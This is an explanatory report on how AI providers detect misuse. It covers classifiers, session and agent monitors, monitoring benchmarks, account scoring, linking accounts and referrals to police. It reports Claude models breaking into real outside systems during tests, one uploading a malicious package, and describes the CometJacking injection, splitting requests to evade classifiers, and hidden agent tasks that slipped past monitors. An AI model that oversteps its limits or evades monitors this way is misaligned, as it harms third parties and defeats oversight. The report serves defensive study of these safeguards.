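The top 5% of AI users in LayerX's data are roughly 2.5% of the workforce, because only about half of employees used AI at all during the year. Akamai therefore overstates the size of the group when it refers to "the 5% of high-risk employees".

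All of these numbers measure exposure, not risk per use. Even a count of leaks per conversation wouldn't show whether power users are more careless, because their conversations averaged 18 prompts, compared with 2 overall. If every prompt had a 1% chance of containing confidential text, about 2% of 2-prompt conversations and 17% of 18-prompt ones would contain some. Power users would seem more than eight times as careless per conversation, although their risk per prompt was the same.

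Even the overall number of leaks is uncertain. *Your Power Users Are Your Biggest AI Risk*, a commentary on LayerX's data, reports sensitive data in just over 6% of workplace AI conversations. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), from another security vendor, reports it in 39.7% of interactions with AI tools. The two companies' customers may differ, but a gap this large probably also reflects different definitions of "sensitive" and of an interaction. Sensitive data in a prompt also isn't always a leak, since an employer may have approved the tool to handle such data.

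The share of conversations containing sensitive data also varied widely between tools in LayerX's data. According to the commentary, it was 12.6% for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, 8.4% for ChatGPT and 3.7% for Microsoft 365 Copilot. ChatGPT had more than 55% of all conversations, which implies roughly three quarters of the sensitive ones. A company could therefore address most of this exposure by focusing on one product, whoever uses it. Employees may choose different tools for different work, so the rates don't show that one tool makes people more careless than another.

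Akamai has a commercial interest in advising companies to watch power users and in presenting heavy AI use as a danger. It sells security products, and it announced that it was acquiring LayerX, whose software monitors and controls AI use in the browser. Its figures could still be accurate, but the customers who install such software may differ from other employers.

### Incidents caused by AI agents

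An AI agent can cause an incident even if its user is careful. Akamai describes an attack called CometJacking, which targets browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet. An attacker hides instructions in a public web page. When the agent reads the page, it may follow them and send the attacker the user's files, emails and login details without the user noticing. Counting events per account would attribute the incident to the victim, as it would with a stolen access key.

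Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Customers played no part in causing them. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

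Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly, though the models did not try to hide what they were doing. The incidents therefore had at least two causes. A properly isolated test would have kept even a reckless model away from real systems, and a more cautious model might have stopped when it recognized that the systems were real. Monitoring customers with a bad record would not have prevented any of the four incidents.

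These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often ordinary agents go wrong for similar reasons. The models were doing hacking exercises, whereas most office agents work on code, documents and email. But the cases illustrate how a faulty set-up can make a user look accident-prone. If one engineer starts ten tests in the same wrongly connected environment and the agent causes an incident in each, that engineer's account will have ten incidents, even though a colleague who started the same tests would have had them too.

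There seems to be little public evidence on whether some users of coding and office agents have more errors, data loss or unsafe approvals than others. Companies describe individual failures but rarely say how many similar runs went well or what the agent had permission to do. Without that information, it is easy to confuse the effects of a person's carelessness with the effects of the settings they work under.

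Suppose that agents cause four incidents per thousand runs when they can delete files without asking, and one when they have to ask first. An experienced developer lets the agent delete without asking in 90% of runs, and a beginner does so in 10%. The developer will have 3.7 incidents per thousand runs and the beginner 1.3, even though they have the same rate under the same setting. If the developer's work requires letting the agent delete without asking, a warning about carelessness would achieve little, while a backup before every deletion would protect both of them.

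An employer could separate the two explanations by comparing different people under the same settings, and the same people under different settings, on similar tasks. It could also randomly assign some teams to approve deletions for a month. If incidents fall in those teams regardless of who is using the agent, the permission setting matters. If a few people still have far more incidents than colleagues with the same settings and similar work, the case for giving them training or closer supervision is stronger.

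## Monitoring single messages and whole sessions

A provider can prevent some harm without knowing which users are likely to cause it. It can check each message by itself (content-level monitoring) or judge a whole conversation or agent run as it unfolds (session-level monitoring). Both work on stolen, shared and newly opened accounts.

### Matching files against known material

The simplest check is to compare uploaded images with a database of known illegal ones. The provider computes each image's hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and looks for a match. A simple hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but a perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the image.

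According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses hash matching to find child sexual abuse images that people upload to its products. Hash matching misses new images because they aren't in any database, so Anthropic also runs a classifier, a model trained to recognise a category of content.

In the first half of 2026, matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC, about six times as many as the classifier. This doesn't mean matching works six times as well, because people may upload far more old material than new. Anthropic doesn't publish how many uploads it checked, how many matches were wrong or how much it missed, so we can't calculate a detection or false-alarm rate for either method. The reports probably overrepresent people who share old images, because matching can catch a known file every time, while the classifier may miss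 a new one.

### Classifying prompts and replies

Most misuse involves text or code that no database contains, so providers use classifiers for these too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which had separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Testers got past it by spreading pieces of a request through harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

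Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore judge the reply together with its prompt. Their system works in four steps:

1. While Claude writes, a probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe is a simple formula applied to activations, numbers that the model computes anyway in order to write.
2. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so that a single odd word can't stop a reply.
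3. If the average passes a threshold, a small separate language model examines the exchange.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second model's score. If the result is too high, it refuses the request.

The probe takes so little compute that it can run on all traffic. For one mid-sized open model, it needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the general idea of filtering with a low-compute check first to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, where such a check discarded most of the candidates.

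Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model for a closer check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those refusals would be correct, so the system would wrongly refuse at most about one harmless query in 2,000.

The new design accounts for only part of the drop in refusals. The first published version refused 0.38% of queries, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused just 0.073%. The savings in computing power are more impressive. The first version added about 23% to the computing power needed to run the model, and the new system uses 3.5% as much as the rebuilt old one. If the rebuilt version also added about 23%, the new system adds less than 1%.

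The new system, which judges replies together with prompts, also seems harder to defeat. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and one in 198,000 against the new system. At the old rate, we would expect about four in that many attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The evidence is stronger if we include two intermediate designs that also judged replies and prompts together. The three newer designs had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. However, the questions and the testers' rewards changed between rounds.

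OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns either subject. If it does, a second model checks whether the reply falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors the activations of the model writing the reply. If they suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops showing new text to the user until another check clears or blocks it.

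Published detection figures come from several kinds of test. OpenAI tested its own monitor on difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from SecureBio, an outside group that sent harmful and harmless biology requests to two models with their safeguards on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta released publicly.

| Safeguard | Test cases | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases blocked |
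|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 | Biology | 94.8% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | SecureBio's biology requests | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | SecureBio's biology requests | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Selected policy violations | 85% | 9% |

Only the two SecureBio rows in the table are directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and SecureBio counted the model's own refusals as well as blocks by a monitor. Those two rows show a familiar trade-off, since Astra's safeguards stopped more harmful requests than Sol's but also stopped almost five times as many harmless ones.

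A fixed set of test cases also can't show how well a safeguard works against someone who keeps trying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found ways around GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had details of the safeguards that a real attacker would not have. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

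### What a single message can't reveal

Content-level monitoring can stop a user's first offence, which ranking users by their past behaviour cannot do. It also makes changing accounts less useful, because a classifier that can recognise a request for malware can block it just as easily when it comes from a new account.

The ScopeCreep operator, however, asked for one small improvement to the code in each conversation. A request to make a program start faster looks the same whether the program is malware or a calculator, and the user may omit the purpose or lie about it.

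Other signs appear only when the conversation is read as a whole. In some of OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, usually no single message reveals that the user may intend harm, though the whole conversation can. For example, a question about when a building closes is more worrying after an hour of angry messages about someone who works there.

### How a session monitor keeps a running judgement

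*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a session monitor by the input it receives, how often it evaluates the session and how it scores suspicion. In most of the paper's tests, a language model rates suspicion from 1 to 10 after each new message or agent step, and the monitor flags the session the first time the score reaches a chosen threshold.

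The monitor has to use information from earlier turns. It can reread the whole transcript before each judgement, or have one model pick out suspicious quotes for another to score. It can also keep a running estimate of the probability that the session is harmful.

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is harmful, and that a certain kind of question is three times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. One such question raises the probability that the session is harmful from 0.01% to only 0.03%. If the user asks eight, and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 3^8, or 6,561, and the probability reaches about 40%. Real messages are rarely independent. Eight questions about one legitimate project can all look suspicious for the same reason, so a monitor that multiplied the odds for each question would overestimate the probability of harm.

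Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help by itself. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were merely given more history missed it, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

Rereading the whole transcript after every message also takes a lot of compute in long sessions. A monitor that does this reads 55 messages' worth of text in a ten-message session and 5,050 in a hundred-message one. Saving earlier computations or judging less often reduces the compute needed, but a monitor that judges only after every tenth message can flag a problem nine messages late.

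### Monitoring what agents do

Timing matters more when monitoring agents than when monitoring text, because a provider can hold back a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it, but nobody can recall an email that an agent has already sent. The wording of a command also doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous. An agent might delete a folder because the user asked it to or because it misunderstood the request, so the monitor needs information about what the user authorised.

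OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra agents in Codex (its coding agent), ChatGPT and one of its developer interfaces. The system checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or making destructive changes that nobody requested. It is meant to catch unintended incidents, while separate monitors look for misuse.

This system runs alongside the agent rather than approving each step in advance. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur first. Some developers' software sends each request separately, without linking it to earlier ones. OpenAI still monitors these requests, but it can't combine them into one run or pause that run automatically. OpenAI says the system uses "significant" computing power but gives no figure.

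Classifiers made for text don't transfer well to agents. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of selected policy violations but only 54% of the cases in which an attacker had planted instructions for an agent. The false alarm rates were about the same (9% and 10%).

### The October 2026 benchmark

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. It covers two kinds of attack, split requests and injections. In a split request, the user divides a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent. In an injection, the harmful instruction comes from outside, such as in an email that the agent reads while working for an honest user.

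The transcripts for split requests include 582 harmful runs, 583 harmless ones and another 582 in which harmless tasks interrupt the harmful ones. In a further 1,644, the agent refuses partway through. The remaining 2,828 involve injections, and the agent ignores the planted instruction in 947 of them.

The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two columns show how often the first flag came at the right time, with a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless runs.

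| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split requests | AUC, injections | Well-timed flags, split requests | Well-timed flags, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| Whole session so far | Content | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Whole session so far | Action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
| Quotes from the session | Action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

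Judging content worked well for split requests but failed completely for injections, where the content monitor flagged 63% of the harmless runs even at its strictest threshold. This is partly because every injection transcript contains a malicious instruction, and the benchmark counts a run as harmful only if the agent obeys it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will therefore tend to flag both harmful and harmless runs. A security team might still want to know about the failed attacks, but it would need an action monitor to learn which ones succeeded.

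Reading the whole session also helped. At the 10% false-alarm limit, the monitor that judged only the agent's current message missed 22% of the split requests, while the one that judged actions using the whole session missed 6%.

The results on timing are much weaker. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one 72-message example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a deceptive email and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a user who has done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would come too late to stop the data from being sent.

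For split requests, monitors that judge actions raised their first flag inside the window in only 33 to 50% of harmful runs. These figures are somewhat too high because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they set thresholds on separate data, the results for Gemma 4 fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was still preparing. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the rates rose by 14 to 27 points. An early flag is much less serious than a late one if it only leads to closer monitoring. It is a bigger problem if the system ends the session in response, because many users who take the same first steps have a legitimate purpose.

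Action monitors running on most of the models also flagged 28 to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, even though no harm had occurred. If a provider counted each of these flags as an event, a user could look like a prolific offender without having received any forbidden help. Attempts can be worth recording, but they should be counted separately from successes.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing kinds of monitor than for predicting how well any of them would work in practice. One AI model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated the tools' replies, and AI models also marked where harm began in split requests. In a check of 40 transcripts, two of these models chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. A 10% false-alarm rate would also interrupt far too many ordinary users, and the results don't show how many attacks the monitors would catch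 at a rate closer to the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's classifiers refuse.

### Estimating what the monitors miss

Even a good session monitor can't detect steps that a user has spread over several sessions. Finding those requires evidence from across the account or from linked accounts. A provider also needs to know how much harm gets past all its monitors. It can't measure this from flags, because they record only what a monitor detected.

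Uneven detection can also make misuse look more concentrated than it is. Suppose that 100 clumsy misusers and 100 skilled ones commit five violations each, and the monitor catches 90% of the clumsy users' violations but only 10% of the skilled users'. The clumsy users then account for 450 of the 500 flags, or 90%, although they committed only half of the violations. A provider that relied on its flags would wrongly conclude that the clumsy users were responsible for most of the misuse.

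Reviewers can estimate what share of harmful conversations a monitor catches by drawing a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not, and checking each one carefully. If the sample contains 50 harmful conversations and the monitor had flagged 40 of them, it catches roughly 80% of them.

To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counts the replies that break OpenAI's rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. It can repeat the measurement on real traffic after release. But the sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Misusers have a reason to opt out, so estimates of deliberate misuse based on this sample would probably be too low.

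At a rate of 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns, a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain about one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) details a more efficient method used by the image-sharing network Pinterest. The method estimates prevalence, the share of all views that went to content breaking a particular rule.

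Each day, the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small constant ensures that even items with very low scores have some chance of selection. A language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rule, and people check some of its decisions. To undo the deliberate bias in the selection, the system divides by each item's selection probability p:

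prevalence = sum of (views × violation / p) / sum of (views / p)

Here "violation" is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums cover the sampled items. An item 20 times as likely to be selected as another counts for a twentieth as much per view.

An AI provider could do the same with conversations. Suppose 10,000 out of a million conversations have high risk scores, and 1,000 of those are harmful, along with 990 of the other 990,000. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain about four harmful conversations. If the provider instead checks 1,000 from each group, it can expect to find about 100 harmful ones in the high-risk group and one in the other. Each high-risk conversation in the sample represents 10, and each of the others represents 990. With those counts, the estimate is 100 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,990, which is the true total.

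But half of this estimate depends on a single conversation. If the sample had contained zero or two harmful conversations from the low-risk group instead of one, the estimate would have been 1,000 or 2,980. When the scores are good, weighting by risk score lets the provider estimate total harm with fewer checks, but it helps much less with harmful conversations that have low scores. To estimate how many of those there are, the provider has to check many conversations that look harmless. If it checked 100,000 from the low-risk group, it would find about 100 harmful ones, and its estimate for that group would usually be within 20% of the truth.

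Samples of this size are now affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that language models cut the cost of labelling by about 95% compared with human reviewers, and that Pinterest typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each rule. In three policy areas, weighting by risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. But too much weighting makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the scores to the fourth power made the margin of error almost three times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few unlikely selections dominated the result.

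The labels themselves also contain errors, and when violations are rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms can double the estimate. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

where f is the share of harmless items that the model wrongly labels as violations and r is the share of real violations that it recognises. If f is 0.1%, r is 90% and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, the true figure is about 0.1%.

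Pinterest's prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so complaints would not have been a good substitute.

Prevalence doesn't show whether a few users cause most of the harm, and a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find out. If a provider samples 1% of conversations and one user has had ten harmful ones, there is a 90% chance that the sample includes none of them and less than a 0.5% chance that it includes two or more. Almost every repeat offender would be missing from the sample or appear in it only once.

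To measure concentration, the provider should sample accounts rather than conversations and check everything each account did during the period. This takes about as much work as checking the same share of conversations, but it also shows repeated misuse by the same account. If only one account in 1,000 is involved in misuse, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain about ten misusers, too few for a reliable estimate of the top 1%'s share. The provider could sample previously flagged accounts at a higher rate and correct for this afterwards, as Pinterest does with risky images. For future work, Dobi and colleagues suggest a related design that samples users and then what each user saw.

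## Monitoring users across sessions and accounts

User-level monitoring judges an account, or several linked accounts, by activity over weeks or months. It can build on the flags that other monitors already raise, in six steps:

1. Gather each account's flags, merging those from the same conversation or burst of activity.
2. Weight the flags by severity and age.
3. Adjust the result for how much the account does.
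4. Link accounts that seem to belong to the same person or organisation.
5. Send the highest-ranked accounts to human reviewers.
6. Act on what the reviewers conclude.

Providers describe the last two steps most openly. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review a flagged account in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* lists three responses to people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material: a warning, a temporary suspension and, after repeated violations, permanent removal. Providers seem to publish little about how they weight flags or adjust for usage, so the numbers in the next examples are illustrative.

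### Scoring an account

Suppose a provider gives a malware flag 10 points and a spam flag 1 point, and halves the value of every flag each 90 days. An account's score is the sum, over all its flags, of

severity × 2^(−age in days / 90)

A malware flag from six months ago still adds 2.5 points, more than two new spam flags. The half-life also determines whether the score can detect misuse spread over a long period. An account with one malware flag every 90 days never gets above 20 points, because old flags fade as fast as new ones arrive. With a half-life of one year, its score would climb towards 64. A provider may therefore want flags for the most serious harms to fade more slowly than flags for spam.

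Not every blocked request should count as a violation. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, triggering an automatic block does not by itself mean that a user broke the rules.

Adjusting for how much each account is used can distinguish between accounts with the same number of flags. In the next table, the average is one flag per 500 conversations, all flags have the same severity and age, and underlying rates vary as much as in the strongly unequal case of a million accounts (shape 0.1). With these values, the formula from the accident research adds 0.1 flags and 50 conversations to each account's record to allow for regression to the mean.

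| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in three months | 6 | 6 |
| Conversations in three months | 3,000 | 40 |
| Flags expected from an average account with the same use | 6 | 0.08 |
| Estimated flags per 100 conversations | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Expected flags in the next three months, with the same use | 6 | 2.7 |

Account A has exactly as many flags as expected from its heavy use, while B has 75 times as many as expected from its use. The difference is even larger after excluding false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, about three of A's six flags are probably mistakes, whereas B would usually have no false flags.

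Reviewers looking for misusers should therefore start with B. But A will probably produce more flags over the next three months, so it may still be worth finding out what causes them. Adjusting for use also makes little sense for the most serious flags. If someone seems to be asking for help with a nerve agent, a reviewer should look at the case even if the account has had 3,000 harmless conversations.

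### What only a long record shows

Some misuse looks harmless in each conversation on its own. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that had Claude play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A reviewer who compared the studio's accounts would find the same setup thousands of times.

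In another of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency used one account to write at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. It had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. One such rewrite looks like routine editing, but opposite versions from the same customer are much harder to explain that way.

User-level monitoring can also reveal that someone is making progress. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It divided the work among many sessions so that none revealed the full purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why. A question about a flight error could come from a hobbyist, but after weeks of work on missile guidance it suggests a weapons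 test.

Waiting for a pattern lets misuse continue, though. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

### Linking accounts

Anthropic found that one person in Bangladesh had used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A program requested the material in batches of 15 headlines and three stories, for a total of at least 1,500 headlines. That is about 100 batches, or three or four per account on average, so without links between them the accounts would have looked like 29 light users.

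One shared feature is rarely enough to link two accounts. Suppose a random pair of accounts has a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to the same person. Suppose also that a feature matches in every pair with the same owner, but in only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs. A match raises the probability of a common owner to about 1%. A second, independent match of the same strength raises it to about 99%.

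Common features are much weaker evidence than rare ones that accounts are linked. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of the same Hong Kong consultancy, wrote their prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Hundreds of millions of people write in Chinese and are active during those hours, but few have any reason to write on behalf of that consultancy.

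Matches are often not independent either, because customers of the same reseller can share several technical features without knowing each other. Anthropic traced a very large campaign to copy Claude's abilities to the Chinese company Alibaba, but found that some of the accounts involved also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had treated the whole network as one actor, it would have blamed Alibaba for its competitors' activity.

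Correctly linked accounts may not all have been used for misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers developing software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine makes sense if the same people control them, since they could move the drone project to any account left open. But counting the accounts as nine weapons developers would inflate the number of misusers.

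Some links between accounts are visible only to another company. Anthropic discovered an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Sharing such tips can uncover people who move between providers, but it can also spread one company's mistake to the others.

### Stolen, shared and replaced accounts

A user-level score depends on matching an account to a person, and that match fails when someone uses a stolen key. The criminals who used a stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, and one of their new victims was a French retail chain. Anthropic also describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media companies, and got into the internal systems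 of at least 14.

In both cases, a risk score would have risen for the victims of the theft, because the attackers had no record under their own names. Comparing an account's current activity with its past activity can help, since a company that has used Claude only to summarise invoices is unlikely to start attacking political parties. This works less well if the owner is a security firm or sends so much traffic that the thief's requests hardly change the total. Once the provider recognises the theft, replacing the key is better than banning the customer, because it removes the thief and lets the owner keep working.

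Shared accounts cause a different problem, because a score for the whole account mixes together the activity of everyone who uses it. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour on a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

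Adjusting for use doesn't reveal one customer's misuse when many customers share an API key. Suppose an online shop has 10,000 customers behind one key, and each has five conversations a month. At one flag per 500 conversations, the shop would have about 100 flags a month, even if no customer is unusual. If one customer tries to misuse the model and adds six flags, the total rises to 106. The total typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the increase wouldn't stand out. With customer identifiers, the provider could see that six flags belong to the same person.

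Providers sometimes have no long record of a user's activity to examine. Some business customers use services with "zero data retention", where the provider does not keep the content of their requests. Anthropic reports that a platform for researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve used such a service to hide what the researchers were doing. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes stronger automatic blocking for logged-out users, which doesn't require a history.

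Bans often fail to keep determined users out. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the research platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further from subscriptions under new identities. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning under another account, but it can enforce this only once it recognises them. It therefore builds detectors for an operation's behaviour, which can still work after the identities change.

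More generally, dividing work across accounts weakens user-level monitoring, because each account then shows only part of the activity.

### Telling the police

A provider can ban a dangerous user's account but may be unable to prevent what the person does next. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account belonging to the suspect in the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge attack. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account without telling the police. So this user, unlike the attacker in the earlier numerical example, already had a record with OpenAI.

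OpenAI employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities. According to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), the company decided that the user's conversations did not meet its threshold of an "imminent and credible risk". A ban stops the provider from seeing what a user does, at least under that account, so OpenAI had less chance of noticing if the danger later became imminent.

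Victims and others affected by the attack have since filed 37 lawsuits, and the province of British Columbia has filed another. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's safety team recommended informing the police but management decided only to suspend the account, according to the Korean legal column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (Jeong [정], 2026). OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. No one has yet proven how specific the conversations were or whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack.

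OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April 2026 for not alerting the police. On 28 April, the company published its community safety commitments, which include telling the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Accounts of the 2025 decision use the same wording, but OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, since a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

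Human review can also make matters worse. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to the complaint, a member of the safety team restored it the next day, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. Police arrested him the following January, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If the allegations are correct, the automated decision was better than the human one.

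Later reporting raised the question of whether OpenAI should have told the police about many more users. A Wall Street Journal investigation of 25 July 2026, summarised in CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), found that ChatGPT had given detailed answers to hundreds of people who asked for instructions on biological weapons and poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) adds that most of the requests concerned poisons and that experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it notifies them when it considers a danger credible and real.

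The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* shows that user behaviour was only part of the problem. Before these reports, OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Withholding an answer is more useful than suspending hundreds of people after they receive it.

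It is harder to say whether all of them should have been reported to the police. Some of the users may have been curious or writing a crime novel, and a police report can do lasting damage to an innocent person. A long record helps most with this judgment, because it may contain evidence of intent that a single question lacks. For example, a request for an untraceable poison is much more worrying if the same user has spent weeks complaining about a relative.

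OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges. The total alone can't show whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few. To find out, OpenAI would have to follow up both the cases it referred and a sample of those it investigated but did not refer.

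OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not promised figures on the outcomes of referrals. It claims that referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian government. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

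The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the gap is serious, because without the replies investigators can't tell whether the chatbot encouraged a plan or whether the user was answering as a character in a story. The case shows that a referral can lead to an arrest, but no one has yet established that this one prevented a murder.

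Providers also face legal risks whether they hand over a user's conversations or stay silent. In South Korea, Jeong explains, staying silent may lead to a negligence claim, while handing over conversations may require the company to prove under privacy law that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. A company that looks for dangerous users may also take on more responsibility than one that never looked. Jeong recommends settling in advance who decides and by what criteria, and keeping a tamper-proof record of each decision.

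Companies can also take steps short of a ban or a call to the police. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may also temporarily pause an account after several such chats. This gives reviewers more time to decide whether the user is planning an attack.

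### Granting access to known users

A provider can restrict sensitive help for everyone and relax the limits for users who show a legitimate need, instead of looking for users to distrust. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Users apply for adjusted safeguards, and each program has its own conditions. According to Anthropic, other AI companies have taken similar steps for their most advanced biology models.

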